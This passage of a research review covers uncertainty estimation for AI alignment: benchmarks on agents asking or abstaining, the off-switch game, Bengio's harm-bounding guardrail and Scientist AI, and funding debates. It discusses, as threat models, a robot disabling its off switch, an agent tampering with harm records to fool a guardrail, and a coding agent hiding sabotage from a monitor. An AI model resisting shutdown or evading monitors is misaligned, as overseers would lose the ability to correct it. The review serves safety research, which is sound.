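| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest pass rate. It asked many irrelevant questions, which lower Ask-F1 but don't make a program fail. Ask-F1 may still be a fair measure of what users want, because they have to answer those questions.

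Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on Ask-F1. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work. Success depends unusually strongly on asking in this benchmark, because its designers kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking. In ordinary work an agent can often guess a missing detail correctly, so better questions would probably raise its success rate by less.

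Sometimes asking isn't enough and an agent should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is safe to carry out, and the other has a single change that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent must handle both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents cancelled a flight and only then noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A test based only on the final message might have counted this as a proper refusal, so Liu and colleagues also checked the agents' actions.

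In these experiments, skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at completing tasks, so more capable agents won't necessarily know when to stop. *AgentAbstain* and *HiL-Bench* show how much room agents have to improve, but neither gives the agent a separate uncertainty estimate and measures whether it helps. Better estimates may be only one way to improve.

### Length bias in tests of uncertainty

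Even the scores used to compare uncertainty methods can be wrong, because researchers have to grade the answers before they can check whether a method finds the incorrect ones. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that common ways of grading answers distort this comparison.

Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is Paris". A common grading rule measures word overlap, counting both the share of the reply that matches the reference and the share of the reference that appears in the reply. The reply scores 0.29, below the usual pass mark of 0.5, so the rule marks a correct answer as wrong. An uncertainty method that multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a reply also penalizes length. If each word has a probability of 0.9, the one-word answer gets 0.9 and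 the six-word answer gets 0.53. The method therefore rates the longer answer as more uncertain, and its test score improves because the correct answer was graded as an error.

Santilli and colleagues prove that grading errors favour some uncertainty methods over others when the errors are correlated with the methods' scores. Random errors don't favour any method, and at worst pull every AUROC towards 0.5. They compared eight methods on four datasets with four language models, and changing only how they graded the answers changed the ranking of the methods. Under several word-overlap rules, answer length looked like a competitive measure of uncertainty. When another language model graded the answers, length came last. Human annotators checked 450 answers and agreed most with the grades from language models.

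Grading with a language model can introduce a different bias if the same model also helps produce the uncertainty estimate, because the grades and the estimate may share mistakes. *ReDAct* has a milder version of this problem. Its AUROCs rely on GPT-5.2's labels of which of the small model's steps were wrong, and GPT-5.2 was also one of the large models that took over uncertain steps. The share of chores completed doesn't depend on those labels, so it is more trustworthy than the AUROCs.

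### When acting on uncertainty helped

Acting on uncertainty helped most when it directed effort to choices that mattered. Double Thompson sampling did this by comparing answers that might be the best. The ensemble in Gleave and Irving's experiment could only pick from existing pairs, which may have been about equally informative. The benefit also depends on the task. Gleave and Irving cite earlier work by Christiano and colleagues on simulated robots and Atari games, where choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement helped in about three quarters of the tasks.

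Referral also requires a more accurate judge for the uncertain cases. In the mathematics part of RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 was 96% accurate and the reward model 60%, and referring 44% of all pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 84%. In the safety part, the reward model was 91% accurate and DeepSeek-R1 92%, so referral added less than two percentage points. Uncertainty estimates may be especially valuable for safety judgements, but only if a person or a better model can resolve the uncertain cases.

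The clearest gains came in experiments that used simulated raters or tests with known answers. None of the experiments examined whether uncertainty estimates improve the outcome when an evaluator is unsure about a long and possibly deceptive piece of work, which is the harder case for alignment.

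## Formal arguments that uncertainty makes an AI system safer

Uncertainty estimates have had modest practical success in experiments, but the theoretical case for them is more ambitious. In theory, a system that is unsure what people want, or what its actions will do, better achieves its own objective by accepting correction, and a guardrail can use that uncertainty to limit harm.

### The off-switch game

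*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off, so if it simply maximises that objective, it has a reason to disable the switch even without a survival instinct.

The robot in the game tries to maximise value to a person, but it isn't sure how valuable its action would be to them. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it.

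Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which. Acting at once yields $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits and leaves the switch alone, the person allows the action when it is worth +10 and presses the switch when it is worth −20, which yields $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$ on average, the best of the three options.

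A robot that is certain of its action's value gains nothing by waiting. If it knows the action is worth +10, acting and waiting both yield 10. If it knows the action is worth −20, switching itself off and waiting both yield 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a person who always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that both a good and a bad outcome are possible.

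The proof holds only if the person's decision carries information. If the robot models the switch as tripping at random, waiting is at best as good as the better of its other two options.

### When the person makes mistakes

If the person in the example decides wrongly a fraction $e$ of the time, waiting yields $6 - 14e$, so it still beats switching off as long as $e$ is below about 43%. A more confident robot tolerates far fewer mistakes:

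| Robot's probability that the action is worth +10 | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the case in which the robot's belief about the value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is then

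$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where $\pi'$ is how steeply the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's sensitivity to what the action is worth. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overrulings were random. Their example of a negative $\Delta$ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is in little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

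Later analyses support the same conclusion. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. This doesn't show that uncertainty is enough on its own.

Making a robot as unsure as possible would leave it of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the value that a robot produces when its variance is larger or smaller than the evidence warrants. The value peaked where the variance matched the true posterior, and excess variance reduced it more when the robot had more actions to choose from. Because an overconfident robot is also hard to correct, the argument for uncertainty supports calibrating the robot's uncertainty to the evidence.

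### What happens when the system has finished learning

The table also illustrates the best-known objection, which alignment researchers call the problem of fully updated deference. As a robot observes people, it becomes more knowledgeable and presumably more capable, but it also moves down the rows and its incentive to wait shrinks towards zero. A system that had learned all it could from people would have no reason to defer to them.

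Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that in their model the person is the only source of information about the action's value. If the robot has another source, it may do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. With a person who errs 5% of the time, waiting in the original example yields 5.3, while disabling the switch and looking up a perfectly reliable answer yields 6.

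One reply is that a system which has learned people's values correctly will do what they want anyway, so they lose little when it stops deferring. This assumes that the system did learn the right values, and an off switch is there in case it didn't. Another reply, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give in a footnote, is that knowing someone's values isn't the same as knowing the facts. A robot that knows exactly how much its owner dislikes delays may not know that the bridge ahead is closed, and if the owner might know, the robot should still defer to the owner. This reply becomes weaker as systems come to know more than the people overseeing them.

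### A wrong model of the person

A system that infers what people want from what they do can reach the wrong answer if its model of how people choose is wrong. Suppose a robot watches someone choose between products A and B 20 times on a website that lists them in random order. She picks A 13 times and B 7 times. The robot starts with even odds and assumes that people pick what they prefer 80% of the time, so each choice of A multiplies the odds that she prefers A by 4 and each choice of B divides them by 4. The odds come to $4^{6}$, or 4,096 to 1, which makes the robot 99.98% sure that she prefers A. But if she was clicking on whichever product came first, her choices are not evidence of which one she prefers.

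The robot has much more reason to check with her if it also considers a second model of how she chooses. If it had started with a 5% probability that she clicks on whatever comes first, the same 20 choices would leave about a 6% chance that she prefers B. Suppose buying the product she prefers is worth +10 and buying the other is worth −20. With both models, the robot would check with her before buying even if she answered such questions wrongly up to about 12% of the time, whereas with one model it would check only if she answered wrongly less than 0.05% of the time.

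The remedy covers only the mistakes that a designer thought to include. If every model on the list is wrong, more data will usually make the robot settle on whichever fits best, and it may end up certain and mistaken. An ensemble wouldn't reveal this if all its members interpreted her clicks the same way. A designer could keep the robot's uncertainty above some minimum, but this would bring the drawbacks of underconfidence to every action the robot was right about.

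### A bound on the probability of harm

The off-switch game is about uncertain values, whereas Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, deal with uncertainty about how the world works. They ask how a guardrail, a program that checks an AI system's proposed actions and blocks the risky ones, could limit the true probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct.

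The problem is like that of a committee whose members hold rival theories, one of which is right. If the members average their forecasts, the majority can outweigh the one who correctly predicts a disaster. Going by the most alarming forecast is always safe, but it lets a member with an implausible theory veto everything. The proposal is to go by the most alarming forecast among theories that are still plausible.

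Take three theories of what will happen if an agent carries out some action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 5% | 90% |

The average forecast is 7.7%. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and all higher-ranked theories. Theory 2 has 25% out of a total of 95%, a fraction of about 0.26, and theory 3 has 5% out of 100%, a fraction of 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and reports a 10% risk. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it keeps all three and reports 90%.

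Suppose the true theory had a probability $p$ before any data came in, and the designer will tolerate a probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. If $\alpha < \delta p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \text{ kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

for every action at every step. The proof is short. The data come from the true theory, so on average the inverse of its posterior probability doesn't rise. It follows that the chance of its posterior ever dropping below $\delta p$ is at most $\delta$. As long as it stays above that level, it holds more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the total, so the guardrail keeps it, and the highest forecast among the kept theories can't be lower than the true one.

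This version holds even if the data change over time, for example because the agent's own behavior changes. Bengio and colleagues also give a version for independent observations from a fixed source. In that version, the guardrail uses the forecast of whichever theory has the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm (theory 3 in the table). After enough data, that forecast is at least as high as the true risk. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, so an operator couldn't tell whether the guarantee had started to apply.

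### What the bound assumes, and what caution costs

Both versions require the true theory to be on the list with a probability above zero. This is a strong assumption because a theory has to describe everything relevant to an AI agent's actions. Bengio and colleagues list it as an open problem and hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations. A large list doesn't solve the problem. If the true theory starts with a probability of one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, $\alpha$ has to be below one in 100 million. The guardrail must then account for theories that the evidence has almost ruled out.

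They tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so pursuing reward conflicts with staying safe. Ten unknown binary numbers determine the average payouts, which makes 1,024 possible theories, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. Each game lasted up to 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 games per setting.

With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large $\alpha$, it rarely rejected anything, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of pulls with a true explosion risk of 50%. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average forecast, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The cautious bound therefore had no clear advantage over averaging in the one test where researchers could compute everything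 the theorem requires.

Even a guardrail given the true theory failed often when it allowed any pull with up to a 10% risk of an explosion. If each of 25 pulls carries that risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. The risk allowed for each action therefore has to be far lower than the total risk people would accept.

Outside such toy problems, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, and for modern networks even a close approximation takes too much computation. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the probabilities quickly. But they also ask how to stop the agent that proposes actions from exploiting errors in the estimates, much as a policy finds answers that a reward model overrates.

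The guardrail may also fail if an agent tampers with the records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records harm. No data can distinguish the two theories while the records are accurate, but tampering makes the data favor the second theory, which is wrong. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the guardrail will probably still include both theories among its candidates when the agent first has a chance to tamper. It can then block the attempt if the correct theory counts tampering as harm, though this protection may be gone after a successful attempt.

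### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and others, proposes a whole system along these lines, called Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor that has no goals and estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. It could help researchers with hypotheses, or serve as part of a guardrail by estimating the harm that another system's action would cause.

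*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design formally. Before training, software rewrites most text as a record of who said what, so that the Predictor is trained on "someone claimed X" rather than on X as a fact. The truth of X is a hidden variable that the Predictor has to estimate. Developers never reward the Predictor for its answers' effects on the world, which is meant to remove any pressure to manipulate people.

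The Predictor can answer directly or reason through intermediate statements. Suppose it directly assigns a 10% chance that a program will leak passwords. It also assigns a 40% chance that the program contacts an outside server, a 50% chance of a leak if it does, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The last three figures imply a leak probability of $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.01 = 20.6\%$, about twice the direct answer. Training is supposed to penalise such conflicts. Today's language models haven't had this training, and *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work in which their probabilities broke even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

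The guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it says nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The remaining danger is a Predictor that hides risks from the guardrail. The central theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with about the same training loss, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

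Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. That figure depends on independence. If a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise slow emotional manipulation, caused all the errors, the share would be 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the argument weakens if harmful errors happen to lie where Predictors can vary a great deal without changing their loss.

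According to the paper, neither $C$ nor $R$ is "directly computable in practice". Researchers could refute a claimed value of $R$ by finding many dangerous Predictors at one level of loss, but a failed search wouldn't confirm it. The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimate of harm rather than by actual harm, so if the training data contain too little about some hazard, even a perfect Predictor could miss it. Designers also have to show separately that many answers, each safe enough to release, don't add up to an unacceptable risk, the same problem as with the 25 pulls.

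### What LawZero has published, built and raised

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. It started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. The donors included Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A Gates Foundation grant in August 2025 helped bring the total to more than US$35 million, according to Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (2025). In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said it would use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

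The published work is mostly theory. Besides the formal case, LawZero lists a non-technical overview and an experiment showing that language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters can tell when someone has disturbed their internal activity. As of late 2026, its research page lists no released version of Scientist AI. The formal paper specifies what the software that rewrites the training text must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. Its list of future work includes two problems in uncertainty quantification, which are approximating the posterior efficiently "with calibrated uncertainty" and estimating the error in the guardrail's own risk estimates.

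LawZero claims in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the Predictor, but a guardrail that withholds answers still trades usefulness for safety, as the slot-machine experiment showed.

### Why few researchers have taken up estimation

These arguments are up to a decade old, but they have drawn few alignment researchers to the estimation problem. The reasons have to be inferred, but several likely ones follow from the arguments themselves.

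Standard theory gives people who train AI systems a reason to ignore uncertainty about rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves just as it would if it were certain the reward was the average of the possibilities. Ordinary RLHF comes close to this case, since the policy can't question the human judges while it trains against a fixed reward model. Consistent with the theory, Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging an ensemble of reward models usually worked about as well as penalising disagreement among them. The off-switch argument applies only when a system can ask a person and act on the reply.

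Researchers persuaded by the off-switch game also have more obvious things to work on than ensembles. The game's results depend on how well the robot models human values and mistakes, so the natural next step is a better theory of how people choose. Researchers persuaded by the objection about fully updated beliefs may see little point in refining uncertainty that will disappear. They can look for safeguards that don't depend on uncertainty, such as the 2015 proposal by Soares and colleagues to make an agent indifferent to being switched off.

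The harm bound assumes the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues list how to allow for errors in an approximate posterior as the last of their open problems. A team that halved the error in a reward model's uncertainty estimates would have a useful result, but couldn't use the theorem to turn it into a better guarantee.

Commercial demand is weak too. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still pursuing autonomous agents, under pressure to earn money soon and cut costs. He hopes to demonstrate the method on a small scale, then persuade donors, governments or laboratories to pay for a version as large as the leading models. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he told reporters that the guardrail must be "at least as smart"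 as the agent it monitors. By that standard, a university group could test an estimation method on a 7-billion-parameter model but couldn't build a guardrail for a frontier system.

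## Arguments over whether to fund more of this research

Better uncertainty estimates could make a chatbot less likely to be confidently wrong, flag reward model scores that are poorly supported, or show when a person should check an automated safety verdict. Most arguments about funding apply to only one or two of these uses. CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"*, a summary from a research centre at Georgetown University, says more generally that good estimates would make people less likely to over-rely on AI outputs and make AI systems less likely to take harmful actions in unusual circumstances. That general case is easy to accept, but a funder also has to know whether research would produce such estimates and whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

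### Safety verdicts without error bars

The argument for funding work on evaluators is based on their role in safety testing. People can't read every answer in a large test, so developers often use a language model to judge whether each one is harmful. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers use evaluation results to decide whether to add safeguards, restrict access or delay a release. But small differences in prompting can change the results, and public reports often give too little detail.

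There is good evidence that these judges are unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits safety judges against 6,642 human-verified labels. It criticizes the usual way of validating judges for ignoring how real attacks vary in the attacked model's writing style, the distortion of its output, and the ambiguity of the scenario. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that small changes, such as in the style of a model's output, shifted safety judges' results by up to 0.24. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found judges unreliable at spotting safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, but better at spotting overt harms such as violence.

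Errors that depend on style can reverse a comparison. Suppose a judge misses 5% of harmful answers written as plain prose and 29% of those written as lists, and never raises a false alarm. Two models each give harmful answers to 20% of prompts, but the first writes prose and the second writes lists. The judge will flag 19% of the first model's answers and about 14% of the second's, so the second will look safer.

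None of this shows that an uncertainty estimate would catch the mistakes. People could more simply estimate the second model's true overall rate to within about two percentage points by reading 1,500 of its answers, chosen at random.

Reading answers at random doesn't work for finding rare harms. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,500 will probably contain no harmful answers. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will produce about 100 false alarms for each real case. Some industries set failure limits far below one in 10,000. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing, which is one in a billion flight hours. To find rare harms, people need help choosing which answers to read, and a good uncertainty estimate could provide it.

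A monitor that must allow or block individual actions also needs more than an average error rate. In *arradiat's shortform*, the doctoral student who looked for coverage of uncertainty in the safety literature asks what happens when a monitor can't detect that it has too little data. This concern is the best argument for funding research on evaluators. It rests on solid evidence that judges fail, but also on a guess that researchers can learn to predict when they will fail.

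### Whether calibration comes with capability

The case for funding research on the calibration of models' own answers depends largely on whether calibration improves by itself as models get better. Charlie Steiner, who reviewed the technical literature for alignment researchers in *Neural uncertainty estimation for alignment*, expects models that generalise better to be well calibrated over a wider range of inputs. If he is right, a funder could wait for better models instead of paying for this research.

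*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence against waiting. The title refers to presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. To find benchmarks that make this possible, the paper measures how closely each safety score tracked general capability across dozens of models. A correlation near 100% means the benchmark ranks models almost exactly as general tests do, so any stronger model will probably score better on it.

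For calibration, they used accuracy as the measure of capability. They tested language models on MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, and image classifiers on ImageNet. A positive correlation means that more accurate models did better on the calibration measure:

| Calibration measure | Chat models | Base models | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 2.5% | 15.2% |
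| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

Base models are language models before the later stages of training that turn them into chatbots. RMS calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 40% as low, so calibration is largely separate from capability when measured by RMS calibration error, but almost the same as capability when measured by the Brier score.

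The two measures differ because the Brier score contains an extra term. If $a(c)$ is the share of correct answers among those given with confidence $c$, then

$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\left[(a(c)-c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[a(c)(1-a(c))\right]$$

The first term is the squared RMS calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when a model is nearly always right. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and assigns 100% confidence to every answer, while another is right 60% of the time and assigns 60%. The first model's Brier score is $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10$ and the second's is $0 + 0.24 = 0.24$. Lower is better, so the overconfident model scores much better even though its calibration error is 10 points and the other model's is zero.

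Ren and colleagues therefore recommend RMS calibration error for comparing models, although a model can still score well on it by giving every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy. They accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare several techniques on a single model. A funder could reasonably ask grantees for that comparison.

The low correlations are imprecise. If the 20.1% correlation covers all 26 chat models in the study, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −20% to 55%, so a moderate correlation with accuracy is still possible. The gap between the two measures is much too large to be due to chance. The models are old, from the time of Llama 3, but more capable models were still badly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam in mid-2025.

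Calibration may be easy to improve on purpose even if it doesn't improve with capability. Ren and colleagues report that most critics of calibration research say the work is too easy or not important enough. The experiment by Damani and colleagues supports the first complaint, at least for questions with known answers, because changing the training reward removed most of a small model's calibration error. If a developer can do that in an ordinary training run, it's hard to see why a charity should fund research on it.

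All these measurements concern models' confidence in their own answers. Steiner is optimistic except about small models trained on limited data, a description that fits many reward models. Ren and colleagues didn't test reward models or safety judges, so their correlations don't show whether either improves with scale.

### The case for Bayesian deep learning

In *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) make a much broader case for investment. They argue that machine-learning researchers focus too much on accuracy, and that methods based on a posterior distribution over a network's parameters would help with overconfidence, scarce data and changing conditions. In their opening example, they give two chatbots the formula for sulfuric acid and ask whether it is called osmium tetroxide and how confident they are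 in the answer. Both wrongly say yes, Bing Chat with 100% confidence and Llama 2 with 90%.

The example shows overconfidence but doesn't show that Bayesian methods would fix it. If nearly every plausible setting of the parameters gives the same wrong name, averaging over them will too. The argument about scarce data is more relevant to alignment. Developers usually fine-tune large models on small datasets, and human comparisons are expensive, so many reward models may fit the data. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest using Bayesian methods to choose which examples people should label when fine-tuning with human feedback, and cite early work on Bayesian reward models.

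The position paper concedes that scalability is the main obstacle to wide adoption and that researchers have barely explored Bayesian approaches to large language models. It also calls for more meaningful applications to show that the methods are more than a proof of concept. Most importantly for a funder, it accepts that estimating uncertainty should take about as much computation as an ordinary prediction, since otherwise the extra computation might be better used to improve accuracy. Last-layer estimates for reward models already meet that standard, but they treat only a small part of the network as uncertain.

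A co-author defended the paper a year later in a post of the same name on Neptune's blog (2025). In the post's example, a commuter has to reach work within 30 minutes. One tool predicts 28 minutes through the city and 32 by highway, and another predicts 35 and 25. The true times are 32 and 25. The first tool has the lower average squared error once a third route is included, but anyone who follows it will be late. A third tool predicts 25 minutes through the city, give or take 8, and 27 by highway, give or take 2. Given those ranges, the commuter would choose the highway, even though the tool's best guess is shorter for the city.

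The example is a good argument for testing methods on decisions. Papamarkou and colleagues also recommend this, and they propose benchmarks in which each choice affects what a system learns next, such as designing a series of experiments. In this kind of task, double Thompson sampling needed fewer comparisons from raters, which is encouraging evidence, although the raters were simulated, not human.

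The co-author writes that the old complaint that Bayesian deep learning doesn't work "truly was the case until only very recently". According to the post, approximate methods now add little overhead to training and have helped in healthcare, robotics and other sciences. They remain harder to use than ordinary deep learning because engineers have to choose a prior and an approximation method, then find software that fits their network.

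These claims come from an advocate. Tim Rudner, another of the paper's 25 authors, also wrote the brief that CSET's summary condenses, with Toner, so the paper and the summary are not independent endorsements. The experiment by Damani and colleagues challenges the paper's focus, since it greatly reduced overconfidence without using a posterior. The case for Bayesian methods is therefore stronger for reward models, where researchers want to know how far scarce data support a score, than for chatbots answering trivia questions.

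### What developers will do anyway

One objection to funding more of this research is that companies already have a commercial reason to reduce confident errors, because customers dislike them. Ren and colleagues note that fewer hallucinations would make language models more practical and reliable. The evidence for this objection is good where customers can see the errors. Google's best models now make far fewer false claims on AA-Omniscience than they did a year earlier, though it is a guess that customers' complaints led to the improvement. No charity could expect to achieve as much by funding academics to work on the same problem.

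Customers never see a reward model's scores. A company has a reason to care about them if bad scores produce a worse chatbot, but it can often fix the problem by collecting new labels or averaging several models, without estimating uncertainty. The commercial incentive to estimate uncertainty is probably weakest for safety evaluators. A judge that sends many doubtful cases to human reviewers costs money and may delay a release, and few outsiders will notice if a company doesn't use one when public reports leave out the error bars.

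That last step is a judgement about incentives. A company might want well-calibrated safety judges to avoid lawsuits or embarrassing incidents, and it could develop them without publishing anything. But private work would not help outside testers, who need to know how far to trust their own judges.

### A deceptive system may be certain

Some alignment researchers worry most about a system that deliberately misleads its overseers, and such a system needn't be uncertain about anything. A coding agent that plants a hidden flaw, for example, might correctly be 99% sure that the program will pass its tests and 99% sure that the flaw will work. Better calibration would not expose the deception, because the agent is hiding its intent rather than misjudging the odds.

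This objection is persuasive against relying on the agent's own confidence, but weaker against using a monitor that estimates the probability of sabotage. A monitor may give two programs the same 2% chance of containing a hidden flaw, one because it closely resembles thousands of harmless programs and the other because the monitor was trained on nothing like it. An overseer who can inspect only one should inspect the second, whatever the agent believes.

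A capable deceiver would learn to submit the first kind of program. If it hides the flaw in code that looks routine, the monitor's estimate may be both low and confident. Uncertainty would then help catch strange or careless sabotage but do little to catch sabotage that is well hidden. How much of the danger comes from each kind is guesswork, since the experiments on abstaining and deferring didn't involve agents that were trying to fool the monitor.

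### Unfamiliar inputs and deliberate search

Uncertainty estimates often fail in the situations where developers most need them, which matters for both reward models and evaluators. Steiner tentatively ranks ensembles first among the methods he reviews but warns that the comparisons use toy problems and don't always replicate. He also points out that a method can look better on unfamiliar inputs simply by being more uncertain. In one study, researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them other images. A network that output a distribution over probabilities was much less certain than the others, which the researchers counted as good. Steiner argues that spreading the probability evenly over all ten digits would be a mistake for the letter B, which could be a badly written 8 or a 13 squashed together but is surely not a 2.

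Optimisation makes the problem worse. Steiner calls this a lack of "robustness to search" and considers it most serious when a network's output also serves as its uncertainty estimate. If a classifier gives an answer a 99.9% chance of being safe, that number is also its confidence, so a search for high scores also selects for high confidence. He expects other methods to be vulnerable too, but a separate estimate at least adds a second check that an unsafe answer would have to pass.

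This protection can weaken quickly as the number of candidate answers grows. Suppose one answer in 1,000 gets a falsely high score, and the uncertainty estimate misses one in 100 of those. Among 12,500 candidates, the most that Coste and colleagues generated for each prompt, about 12 would get a falsely high score, and the estimate would have roughly a 12% chance of missing at least one. Among 100,000 candidates, that chance rises to 63%. Reinforcement learning may find such answers sooner than random sampling, because each high score makes similar answers more likely.

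Supporters of funding can reply that present failures are a reason to do the research. The strength of this reply depends on whether progress seems possible. The experiments on penalties give some hope, because even rough estimates reduced overoptimisation in small systems. But every estimate a network can learn may have the same weakness, and nobody knows whether this is the case for large reward models under heavy optimisation.

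### Uncertainty about what people meant

Steiner began his review expecting the literature to be useful for alignment, but concluded that it was less relevant than he had thought. He attributes this mostly to his own confused expectations. He wanted a measure of an AI system's uncertainty about human values, and neither of the usual kinds of uncertainty fits.

A model learns aleatoric uncertainty from data, but there are no correct labels of human values for it to learn from. Epistemic uncertainty is closer to what Steiner wants. In practice, researchers measure it by how much models trained in the same way disagree. This leaves out any doubt about the training method itself, or about the method used to search the models for a feature that represents some human value.

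For example, a developer might train ten reward models on people's quick reactions to advice, and all ten might score a flattering answer between 0.88 and 0.92. Ten more, trained on what people thought of the advice a month later, might score it between 0.18 and 0.22. The scores within each group vary little, which suggests little uncertainty. The gap of about 0.7 between the groups comes from not knowing which judgements better express what people value, and collecting more quick reactions would not close it.

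Steiner compares the task to communication. Developers try to tell the system something through their choice of data and network design, and the system should be unsure how to interpret them. He admits that he doesn't yet know what he would want from a measure of this uncertainty. He suggests, among other things, designing a game that rewards an AI system for considering diverse interpretations of a human concept, so that the ordinary kinds of uncertainty within the game would cover uncertainty about what the developers mean.

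This argument is conceptual, and it supports research on a different question more than abandoning the field. Developers could already put both groups of reward models into one ensemble, but the ensemble would cover only the interpretations they had thought of, as with the shopping robot and its two models of how a person clicks.

The objection also applies more to reward models than to evaluators. Some questions put to an evaluator have correct answers, such as whether an agent deleted the backups or whether code sends passwords to an outside server. The evaluator's uncertainty about such questions is epistemic in the usual sense. But the question of whether an answer is manipulative or merely persuasive is much closer to Steiner's problem.

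### Returns per researcher

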